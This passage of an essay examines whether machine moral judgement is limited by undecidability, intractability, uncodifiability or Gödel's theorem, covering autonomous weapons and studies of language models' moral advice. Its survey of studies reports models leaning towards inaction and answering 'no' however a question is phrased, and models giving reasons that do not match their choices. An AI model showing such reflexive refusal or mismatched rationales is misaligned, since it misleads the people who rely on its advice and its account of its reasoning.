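But nobody has to accept every program that an engineer offers. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the producer of an autonomous machine to supply an exact specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is a routine computation that always ends. If the rules of proof never allow anyone to prove a falsehood, the engineer with the trap could not get past a guard that releases people only on such a proof. A proof that her software was safe would secure her release, which would make the software unsafe and the proof's conclusion false.

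A rule that demands proofs of safety will turn away some honest engineers, because some safe programs have no such proof. If every safe program had one, a computer could search for a proof and for a bad input at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed, so the guard's question would be decidable. In the thought experiment, the engineers who are turned away go to prison, because the only options are custody and installation. A real railway could send the engineer home and buy its software elsewhere, which would remove most of the injustice even though the question about her code would remain undecidable.

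### A drone that never reaches a verdict

The halting problem also appears in a more ambitious argument in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build ethical behaviour into machines. Its conclusion is that a machine that has inferred its moral principles from examples cannot be a moral agent at all. In this argument, a moral question is an input to a program that has to return a verdict. A military drone, for example, might have to choose between two actions by reasoning in rounds, using the conclusions of each round as premises for the next. This might go on forever. To rule that out, we would want a "Moral Checking Machine", a program that reports whether any given moral reasoner will reach a verdict on any given question, but the halting theorem shows that no such program is possible. The drone may therefore never decide, whereas a human being, according to the argument, always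 decides in the end.

The simplest answer is for the drone's designers to set a time limit, such as ten seconds, and have the drone hold fire if it has not reached a verdict by then. The combined program always stops, whatever the reasoning part does, so no checking machine is needed to confirm that it will. A time limit would not solve the robot guard's problem, because the guard has to decide correctly, whereas the objection to the drone was only that it might never decide. Englert and colleagues deliberately gave the guard unlimited time, and they point out that limiting how long it may hold an innocent person only makes its task harder.

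Whether a drone should hold fire by default is an ordinary moral decision, and its designers can make it in advance, without time pressure. They may still choose badly, because holding fire can be wrong. If a drone protecting a convoy waits, people may die.

The argument also misapplies the halting theorem, which is about methods that must work for every program, whereas the drone runs a particular one. Its engineers may know that this program stops, especially if they wrote it so that it must. A typical language model, for example, does a limited amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text it produces, and its operators can cap the number of fragments.

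*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside the theory of computation, makes the same leap. It infers from Rice's theorem that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems can never be total. That is correct for a tool meant to check every possible program, but people sometimes prove properties of individual programs.

A theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a limit on particular cases. It concerns deterministic systems that are accurate, meaning they never assert anything false, and trusted, meaning people assume they are accurate. For any such system, there is a specific program and input for which people can determine whether the program halts but the system cannot. As in the engineer's trap, the program consults the system about itself and then does the opposite of what the system predicts.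 An accurate system can therefore never answer, and people who trust it can work out what the program will do. However, another system may judge the same program correctly, so this is still not a case that defeats every system.

The argument's remaining claim is that a human always decides, but it does not show this. People freeze, or put off a decision until it no longer matters. When a pilot does decide in time, it is often because time is running out, and the drone's clock forces a decision in the same way. The pilot may also decide badly. If her decision counts as a moral judgement without a guarantee that it is right, we cannot disqualify the drone for lacking that guarantee.

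A defender of the argument can reply that a time limit is not part of moral reasoning. A conscientious pilot stops deliberating because she makes the moral judgement that further thought is not worth the delay, whereas the drone stops because a designer set its limit at ten. To set its own limit well, the drone would have to judge whether more reasoning would change its verdict, and no program can determine that in every case.

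This is the best reply available, and it is right that how long to think should depend on the stakes. But we have no reason to believe that the pilot can always tell whether another minute's thought would change her mind. She relies on experience and rules of thumb, which a program can use too. The reply also shifts the subject from whether the drone's verdicts are sound to whether the drone counts as a moral agent, and a machine might judge well without being one.

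Undecidability can also enter ethics by definition. *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (Baek, 2018) defines the good as uncomputability. Under that definition, no program can recognise every good action, but this is not evidence about goodness in the usual sense.

### Choices that take too long

Most of the moral problems that Stenseke (2024) analyses in *On the computational complexity of ethics* are computable but take too long to solve. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps it requires grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem whose steps double with each added item is intractable, and a faster computer can handle only slightly larger inputs in the same time.

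Suppose an agent wants the best plan it can make from n possible actions, using each at most once. Stenseke simplifies the problem by giving the agent an oracle that reports the value of any plan. The agent still has to compare whole plans, because good actions can combine badly, as when two medicines that each help a patient are dangerous together. Four actions allow 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters. Twenty actions allow about a million plans, or 6.6 × 10^18 if the order matters, and comparing all the ordered plans at a billion a second would take about 210 years.

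Real agents have no such oracle and must estimate the effects of their actions. Stenseke reports that computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes and effects is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast solution. No such method exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Approximating the answer does not always help. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children, and any child left unattended may get up to mischief. In general, no efficient method can even come close to the best allocation of the babysitters' attention.

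One of the results Stenseke cites is that finding the best policy over an unlimited future is strictly undecidable for an agent that can observe only part of its surroundings. If the future has a fixed end, the problem is decidable but still intractable. The undecidability depends on the future being unlimited, as it depended on unlimited inputs in the railway switch example.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If so, perfect moral humans are probably impossible too, since no one can compare 6.6 × 10^18 plans in their head. The agent lacks computing resources, so nothing here calls for a non-computable component.

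The results also depend on how one turns a moral theory into a computing problem. An earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, rated hedonism as less complex than consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. It placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent classes. Stenseke thinks comparing these two may be misleading, because so much depends on what one takes each theory to demand. For example, following a stored rule is quick, but finding a rule that everyone affected could accept may be extremely slow.

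Some researchers look for methods that work within these limits. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) developed a heuristic algorithm that plans sequences of actions with uncertain results, using several moral theories that may disagree. They tested it on the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat the moral theories themselves as shortcuts. An agent with limited resources must trade off how many beings it considers against how thoroughly it reasons about their interactions, and different theories are efficient for different mixtures of the two. On this view, whether an AI system acts morally depends on how much capacity for moral reasoning it has and how it allocates that capacity, rather than on how closely it imitates human verdicts.

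### Blame for missing what nobody could know

The bystander who shoots the villain, unaware that the switch has rusted, does the wrong thing, but few people would blame him for it. People may be tempted to excuse the robot guard's mistakes, or those of the people who deployed it, in the same way, and Englert and colleagues fear that governments will do so. If an autonomous weapon killed people unlawfully, the government responsible could cite a theorem of pure mathematics and call the killings an unfortunate but provably unavoidable exception.

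Undecidability does not excuse a machine's mistake, because the theorem leaves open which kind of mistake the machine makes. In a military version of the switch case, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles to make whole convoys crash. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their programs, with orders to use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. Suppose a drone may fire only after it has found an input that would make the vehicle crash. If its tests are accurate, it will never attack a vehicle whose software is sound. It will miss some malicious programs, but because it runs out of time rather than because of undecidability, since a long enough search would find a bad input for every malicious program. If a drone destroys a harmless convoy, then, someone has allowed it to fire on weaker evidence. That choice may be defensible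 when hundreds of lives are at risk, but the theorem did not force it.

The same asymmetry applies to the engineer. If her software is malicious, the guard could in principle find that out before releasing her, but if it is safe, there may be no proof of safety to find. "Nobody could have known" is therefore most convincing as an excuse for detaining the innocent. But courts place the burden of proof on the accuser and set a deadline, so suspects can go free even if nobody ever proves them guilty or innocent.

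Lack of time is a much more common excuse than undecidability, and often a better one. Stenseke proposes that a moral theory should not demand more computation than the agents who follow it can carry out. We can then hold someone responsible for acting wrongly if they had the time, memory and knowledge that the task required.

For a machine, much of the responsibility lies with the people who gave it a task beyond its resources. Englert and colleagues propose registering every autonomous robot to a legal custodian, who answers for the harm it does. They would also require a tamper-proof log, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It could show investigators whether the guard released the engineer after a month of testing or a minute of it.

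## Judgement that cannot be written down as rules

Anyone can state the robot guard's standard in a sentence, but it is hard to find out what some software will do. Many philosophers think the harder part of moral judgement is the standard itself, because no set of rules that people could write down would capture what a good judge does. Some critics of AI add that computers can only follow rules, and conclude that computers cannot make moral judgements.

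### Rules for applying rules

The classic argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Anyone who applies a rule must first recognise whether it covers the case at hand. A second rule could explain how to recognise such cases, but applying it would raise the same problem, and so on without end. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

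Byers and Schleifer (2010) give a classroom example in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines*. All the children may agree that cruelty is wrong. But if their teacher describes how a pupil was punished, they still have to work out whether the punishment was cruel, and the rule against cruelty does not help them with that.

Kant's regress shows that applying rules must eventually rest on something other than another rule. That something is a trained ability in a person and the hardware in a computer. A processor needs no further rule to carry out an "add" instruction, because its circuits are built so that the signals for two numbers produce the signal for their sum. The regress therefore does not prevent machines from applying rules, although it leaves open whether any machine can recognise cruelty.

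In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the different problem of what makes one way of applying a rule correct. In his example, a teacher shows a pupil the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks him to go on in the same way. The pupil does so until he reaches 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The numbers he was shown fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", as well as infinitely many others.

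Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations, so they cannot be what makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer when she works out 68 + 57. Her inclination to answer 125 cannot make it correct either, because she is inclined to make mistakes in some sums, and others are too long for her to finish in a lifetime. Building a machine to do the sums would not settle the question, because real machines break down, and to call an output a malfunction, one must already know what the machine was supposed to compute. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as answering that people count as following a rule only within a community whose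 members check one another's answers.

This problem cannot show that a task is non-computable, because it also arises for addition, which is computable. It concerns what makes an answer correct, and it would be just as serious for a hypercomputer.

### Virtue without a code

Before a dinner party, the playwright Jean Kerr gave her three young sons a list of rules, such as not using the guest towels or leaving their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table, which no rule had forbidden. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) uses her story to show that following rules well requires understanding their purpose.

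John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that any code meant to capture people's idea of virtue, however subtle, would sometimes strike them as wrong when applied mechanically. "Keep your promises" needs exceptions for when a life is at stake, for promises made under threat, and so on, and people can usually tell that an exception is missing before they can state it. In McDowell's account, a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires, and this sensitivity is more like perception than deduction from principles. Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further, holding that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. For instance, the pleasure an action gives someone usually counts in its favour, but not if the pleasure is a sadist's.

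McDowell's claim implies that every moral code will fail on some case, much as the halting theorem implies that every program meant to decide whether other programs halt will fail on some input. The proof of the halting theorem shows how to construct such an input for any given program. McDowell instead appeals to what people find when they try to write moral codes, which is no evidence about codes too long for anyone to write or read. He was arguing about the nature of moral knowledge, so he did not need to show anything about machines.

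In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' own sentences into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. His main conclusion was that it would be wrong for computers to do the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if they turned out to be able to.

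The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a similar contrast in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present AI systems do, including those based on deep learning, "reckoning". He thinks judgement also requires a commitment to the world that one's representations are about, so that it matters to the judge whether they are true. This contrast is not the same as the one between computable and non-computable processes, because even a machine that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can, would only be reckoning if it had no stake in the answers.

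### An objection to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use uncodifiability to argue against weapons that select their own targets. They wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology became. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
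2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They spend most of their effort on the second premise. They cite McDowell and Dancy, and point out that even philosophers who believe in moral principles often hold that applying them takes judgement. They leave open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. They claim only that a programmed robot could not have whatever judgement requires, citing Hubert Dreyfus's argument that explicit instructions can never reproduce people's tacit knowledge.

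The first premise gets much less defence. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, attacks it in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). He argues that in machine learning, programmers supply a procedure for finding patterns in examples and the machine arrives at its own way of sorting cases, so they do not have to supply any moral principles. He adds that a computer emulation of a human brain, if anyone made one, would not require stated principles either.

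### From "uncodifiable" to "non-computable"

Byers and Schleifer write that computers are incapable of judgement because it is "not an algorithmic, rule-based procedure". They treat "algorithmic" and "rule-based" as meaning the same thing, which is disputed.

People recognise the letter A in thousands of different hands, but nobody can state a rule that picks out all and only the As. A neural network can also learn to recognise them. It takes a scanned letter as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. It multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats this through several layers until it has a score for each letter of the alphabet. It then picks the letter with the highest score. A clerk could do all of this with pencil and paper, so the function is computable. But the weights come from training on labelled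 examples, and nobody can translate them into a statement of what makes something an A.

A skill can therefore be computable even if it cannot be codified, so the argument fails as it stands. The lookup table of moral verdicts is an even simpler counterexample, because it need not contain any general rules.

One could reply that the weights are themselves a very large set of rules. In that sense every program consists of rules, so the first premise of the argument against autonomous weapons is true. But the second premise then loses its support, because McDowell and Dancy were discussing principles that a person could state and apply, and their arguments do not apply to a list of several billion numbers. If "codifiable" keeps its ordinary meaning, the second premise is plausible but the first is false. Neither reading gives good reason to accept both premises.

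None of this proves that moral judgement is computable, but anyone who thinks it is non-computable needs a different kind of argument, such as one based on Gödel's theorem.

Byers and Schleifer were also convinced that no programmer would ever get a computer to simulate human linguistic competence, because they thought mastering language depends on early childhood experiences that no computer would have. Language models have since proved them wrong. They also predicted that computers would never play bridge as experienced humans can, because top players notice tiny hesitations in the bidding. But a machine that misses these hesitations because it has no camera or microphone lacks data rather than judgement.

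### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second objection to autonomous weapons, which applies even if moral judgement can be written down as rules. They accept that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier in identifying targets and carrying out decisions. Danaher illustrates this with a soldier who has sound moral judgement but selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon that does so only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues argue that just war theory requires combatants to act for moral reasons, which the weapon would still not be doing. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons. Such people sometimes get into armies, but they think it would be wrong to deploy large numbers of them as a matter of policy. They do not call for an absolute ban, and accept that the objection could be outweighed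 if the weapons were much better than soldiers at avoiding mistakes.

This objection is about the agent rather than its verdicts, so someone who only wants to know whether a machine's verdicts are sound could accept the objection and still consult the machine.

However, reasons do matter to soundness in one way. A system that has learned to match people's moral verdicts without responding to the features that justify them will copy their mistakes, and may go badly wrong in unfamiliar cases. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes this point by comparison with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, which would reproduce errors such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

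Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that judging requires the ability to step back from any aim, including one's own, and ask whether it is good to pursue. A machine that maximises a fixed reward does not do this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks thinks this helps only in part, because people can want terrible things, and a machine that had become certain of their preferences would have no reason to question those preferences. But Sparks sees no reason why a machine could not question its aims in this way. Nobody yet knows how to build such a machine, but Sparks's account does not require it to do more than compute.

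### Who settles what is correct

Seo and Thorson assume that people, like AI systems, are entirely computational. They distinguish rule-governed behaviour, like the fall of a rock, from rule-following, in which one can make mistakes and be corrected. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that only a community can settle whether someone is following a rule properly. Basketball players share an understanding of what counts as a free throw, and newcomers learn it through coaching and correction. In ethics there may be no agreed community to settle such questions, since people disagree about matters such as abortion and capital punishment.

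Seo and Thorson also discuss Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning system in September 1983 when its computers reported five missiles coming from the United States. His orders were to pass the alert on at once, which could have led to a retaliatory nuclear strike. But he thought it unlikely that the alert could have cleared all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so quickly, and radar operators were not reporting a launch. He correctly reported a malfunction. If people are computational, some program would have made the same decision, but Seo and Thorson ask how a programmer could have known which rules to put in it.

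In 2022 Seo and Thorson judged that models such as GPT-3 were rule-governed but not rule-following, because the models learned from a fixed body of past text and nobody in a living community corrected them. That is less true now that developers adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, which is a form of correction. But the developer decides whose ratings to collect, so it is still an open question which community should do the correcting. Seo and Thorson also warned that AI systems that do take part in moral discussion could be copied easily and reason much faster than people, so they might come to dominate the community whose agreement was supposed to constrain them.

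*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that a medical ethicist trained by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties were involved, including justice and respect for autonomy, and she marked the response she thought was right overall. The program then found a procedure that explained all her verdicts and could be applied to new cases. But it needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

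A non-computable component, such as an oracle, would not resolve moral disagreement. If a moral answer is correct because a community agrees on it, an oracle cannot supply an answer where there is no agreement. If moral answers are correct regardless of what anyone thinks, people who disagree about ethics would also disagree about whether the oracle was reliable.

### How well language models judge

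Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of a language model with a moral expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults first rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those written by other participants. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

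Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from the same column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. Their 187 participants included a panel of academics and clergy. Participants who compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's without knowing the sources preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The panel did so 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of its members made this comparison, too few to show a real preference. In a second experiment, with 642 people, 27.4 per cent of choices favoured AI before participants had seen any advice, compared with 46.8 per cent among people who saw both pieces of advice with their sources and 53.7 per cent when the sources were hidden. Part of the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent may be due to a change in the wording of the question.

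People can prefer worse advice, though. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the average opinion of online raters reading quickly is more reliable than Appiah's considered view. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher overall than those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

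Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) instead tested consistency, which can be done without knowing the right answer. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to four models and 285 Americans. In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. The models were also inclined to answer "no" however a question was phrased, so asking "should I stay?" instead of "should I leave?" could reverse their advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, such rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers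 were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

These faults probably come from the way developers trained the chatbot rather than from a limit on computation. When Cheung and her colleagues compared versions of the model Llama 3.1, the version adjusted for use as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that adjustment had neither, even though all the versions are programs.

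Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the bias towards inaction on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first question is whether you would have him do it, and the second is whether you would stop him if he were already about to. Someone who answers "no" to both lets the deer live in one case and die in the other. The rate of double "no" answers ranged from 6 to 55 per cent across eight models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, with the rate falling from 49 to 11 per cent between two sizes of Llama 3.1. The scenarios were chosen because they divide ethical theories, which raised the rates, and all eight models are well behind the best of late 2026. The model with the lowest rate also answered "yes" to both questions in 23 per cent of pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

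Removing inconsistency does not by itself make a judge better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained with rewards for good moral arguments. After this training, the model reversed its decisions half as often when a dilemma was presented differently, but its moral judgements were less accurate and it more readily accepted the framing of a question.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that researchers have been too pessimistic about models' moral reasoning. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention. Analyses by three leading models had scored only 68 to 72 per cent against these checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write checklists instead, their checklists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. But checklists by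 four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, even though those models' analyses scored under 60. Listing relevant considerations therefore seems to be the easy part, and the checklists are weaker evidence of whether a model can weigh them.

Some models also give reasons that do not match their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) classified more than 600 responses by 13 models to six classic dilemmas and found that this mismatch was systematic in some models. It persisted across model sizes and ways of prompting.

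## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human judgement exceeds computation

A program might exercise good judgement even if nobody can write that judgement down as rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to argue for a stronger claim, that people can recognise truths no program can reach. If they were right, people would be a source of non-computable answers, as the second premise of the argument for non-computable components requires.

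### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough that a program can check whether any given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a system for reasoning about whole numbers, with axioms such as "every number has a successor". A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

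In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel, then 25, published two theorems about formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic. In their modern form they are:

1. If such a system is consistent, there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.
2. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove the statement of arithmetic that expresses its own consistency.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about what the system can prove into claims about numbers. He then constructed a formula G that means, once decoded, "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

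Wrigley points out in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that adding G as an axiom does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. But a larger system can prove the Gödel sentence of a smaller one. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used a principle from outside Peano arithmetic to prove that it is consistent, which implies that its Gödel sentence is true. In an interview for Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), the logician Rachael Alvir stresses that Gödel regarded such statements as unprovable only relative to one system. His theorems leave open whether any mathematical question is unanswerable in every acceptable system.

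### Lucas's and Penrose's arguments

People seem to find it easy to see that G is true, and Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, built an argument on this:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. Therefore, if a machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. Therefore, no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

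According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument works, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle. Lucas offered a way to refute each proposed model of a particular mind, one at a time. He did not claim that people are better than all machines put together.

Penrose applied the idea to the whole community of mathematicians. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that if mathematicians followed an algorithm, it would have to be too complicated for them to check, since otherwise they could construct its Gödel sentence and go beyond it. Yet mathematicians, he argued, break a proof into smaller steps until each one is obvious, rather than accepting results on the authority of obscure rules. However, a step can be obvious to people even if the brain process that makes it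 obvious is far too complicated for anyone to check.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a more exact version, based on the halting problem. Stapp, in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, sets it out in steps, which are roughly these:

1. Number all the programs that take one whole number as input. One of them might, given the number 4, search for a number that is not the sum of four squares. That search never stops, because every whole number is such a sum.
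2. Suppose that a single program A captures all the methods by which mathematicians can establish that a program never stops. Given the numbers q and n, A stops only if program q never stops on input n.
3. If A always receives the same number twice, it is in effect a program with one input, so it has a number on the list. Call the number k.
4. Run A on k and k. If this run stops, program k never stops on input k. But program k on input k is this very run, so it cannot stop.
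5. We have now established that program k never stops on input k, and A cannot establish it. So A does not capture all our methods.

We can draw the conclusion in step 5 only if we know that A is sound. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. He then proposed that brains use some undiscovered, non-computable physics.

Stapp rejects step 2. He argues that even if some computation lies behind each thing mathematicians come to know, a single program need not cover every case, and that assuming it does begs the question. This objection seems weak, because if the mathematical community were a program, one could build A by running that program on each question and stopping when it output "never stops". Stapp's better point is that a real brain deals only with numbers of limited size and gives up on questions that take too long, whereas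 the argument needs numbers and running times without limit.

### Whether we know that we are consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Lucas's argument on the grounds that nobody can know that G is true without knowing that the system is consistent. People can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that too, so this does not yet distinguish people from machines.

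Lucas (2003) replies in *The Gödelian Argument* that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. An inconsistent machine would affirm anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, and minds are more selective. If the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a person who has been assured of the machine's consistency knows that the sentence is true.

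But an inconsistent reasoner need not affirm everything. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that seemed right to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Frege had not been asserting falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5, and when he learned of the contradiction, he stopped trusting the axioms. A program could do the same. Someone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind could also say that they don't know whether it is consistent, in which case Lucas's method of refutation would not apply.

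In 1967 Paul Benacerraf raised another possibility, that each of us is a program but cannot find out which one. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, defends a conclusion like Penrose's but shows why this possibility is a problem for the simple argument. Suppose an experimenter gives a mathematician the code of a program T and tells her that T computes everything she will ever print. She is certain that she is sound, so she can infer that if she is T, then T is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. But she doesn't know that she is T, so she is not justified in printing the sentence, and if she doesn't print it, she has done nothing that T cannot do.

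Lucas answers that it must be possible in principle to know which machine is supposed to represent him, and that other mathematicians and computers could help him make sense of its code. That would help him understand the program, but he could learn whether it represents him only by observing his own behaviour or brain, which is never as conclusive as a proof. People who cannot identify the program have not shown that one exists, but their failure is not evidence that none does, since a function can be computable even if nobody can identify a program for it.

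In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found Penrose's second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* much more interesting than the first. The mathematician only supposes that she is T and works out what follows. If she is T, then T is sound, and it remains sound when "she is T" is added as an axiom. She can state a Gödel sentence for this enlarged system and see that it is true if she is T. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, although it is meant to capture everything she can work out from the supposition, so she is not T.

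Chalmers thought the mistake in the argument was to assume that a person knows she is sound, meaning that she believes nothing false. That assumption leads to a contradiction even without mentioning machines. The contradiction arises when she considers the sentence "I will never believe this sentence." If she believed it, it would be false, and she is certain that she believes nothing false, so she concludes that she will never believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so she now believes it, and it is false. Savelyev's version of the argument still assumes soundness, but only for a limited set of a person's answers, which is easier to accept.

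Real mathematicians make mistakes, and each states only finitely many theorems, which a table could store. The argument therefore has to compare formal systems with an idealised mathematician who never errs or dies. In two 2018 papers called *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*, the philosopher Peter Koellner found that both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail once the assumptions about idealised provability are stated exactly. We can also infer very little from actual mathematicians about what an idealised one would accept after a trillion years of thought. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Feferman (1995) doubted that any single theory could explain the many sides of human cognition, and he called Penrose's hoped-for new science of consciousness a mirage.

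### Ingenuity and intuition

The statistician I. J. Good suggested giving the machine an operator that adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom, then applying the operator again to the result. In his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which introduced oracles, Turing had already studied what such additions can achieve.

A sequence of systems can begin with one such as Peano arithmetic, called S0. S1 is S0 with the added axiom that S0 is consistent, S2 is S1 with the added axiom that S1 is consistent, and so on. Sω combines all of these systems but still cannot prove its own consistency, so the sequence can continue with Sω+1, Sω+2 and beyond. The labels are ordinals, which number the positions in a sequence even after infinitely many steps, and Turing called such families of systems ordinal logics. Defining an infinite stage such as Sω requires a program that lists the earlier stages.

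Turing proved that if a program never stops, some system at stage ω+1 can prove that it never stops. This does not overcome the halting problem, because it relies on a trick in how the list of systems is written. For a given program P, we can write a list that continues S0, S1, S2 for as long as P runs, but that would jump to stage ω+1 if P ever stopped. Stage ω+1 has the axiom that stage ω is consistent. If P stopped, stage ω would include stage ω+1 and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Stage ω+1 can therefore conclude from its axiom that P never stops.

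To trust this conclusion, one must know that the list describes stage ω, which it does only if P never stops. One must therefore already know the answer to the original question of whether P stops. No program can recognise all the correct descriptions of ordinals, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that each intuitive step is easy to accept. In an ordinal logic, the only step that needs intuition is recognising that a description of an ordinal is correct, and everything else is mechanical. Turing did not claim that people could always do this, and he remarked that intuitive judgements are often right but not always.

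Lucas, by contrast, is confident that people can always name more ordinals. No algorithm names all the ordinals a machine might need, but he says mathematicians invent new names when they run out. However, they have done so only a finite number of times, and a program could have produced the same names. To claim that they could continue forever without error is to assume something close to what Lucas set out to prove.

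### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Suppose a machine could list every statement of arithmetic that humans could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By his first theorem, some true statement is missing from the list, so no human could ever prove it. Therefore, either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are arithmetical problems that people can never solve. Gödel had in mind problems about whole-number solutions to equations.

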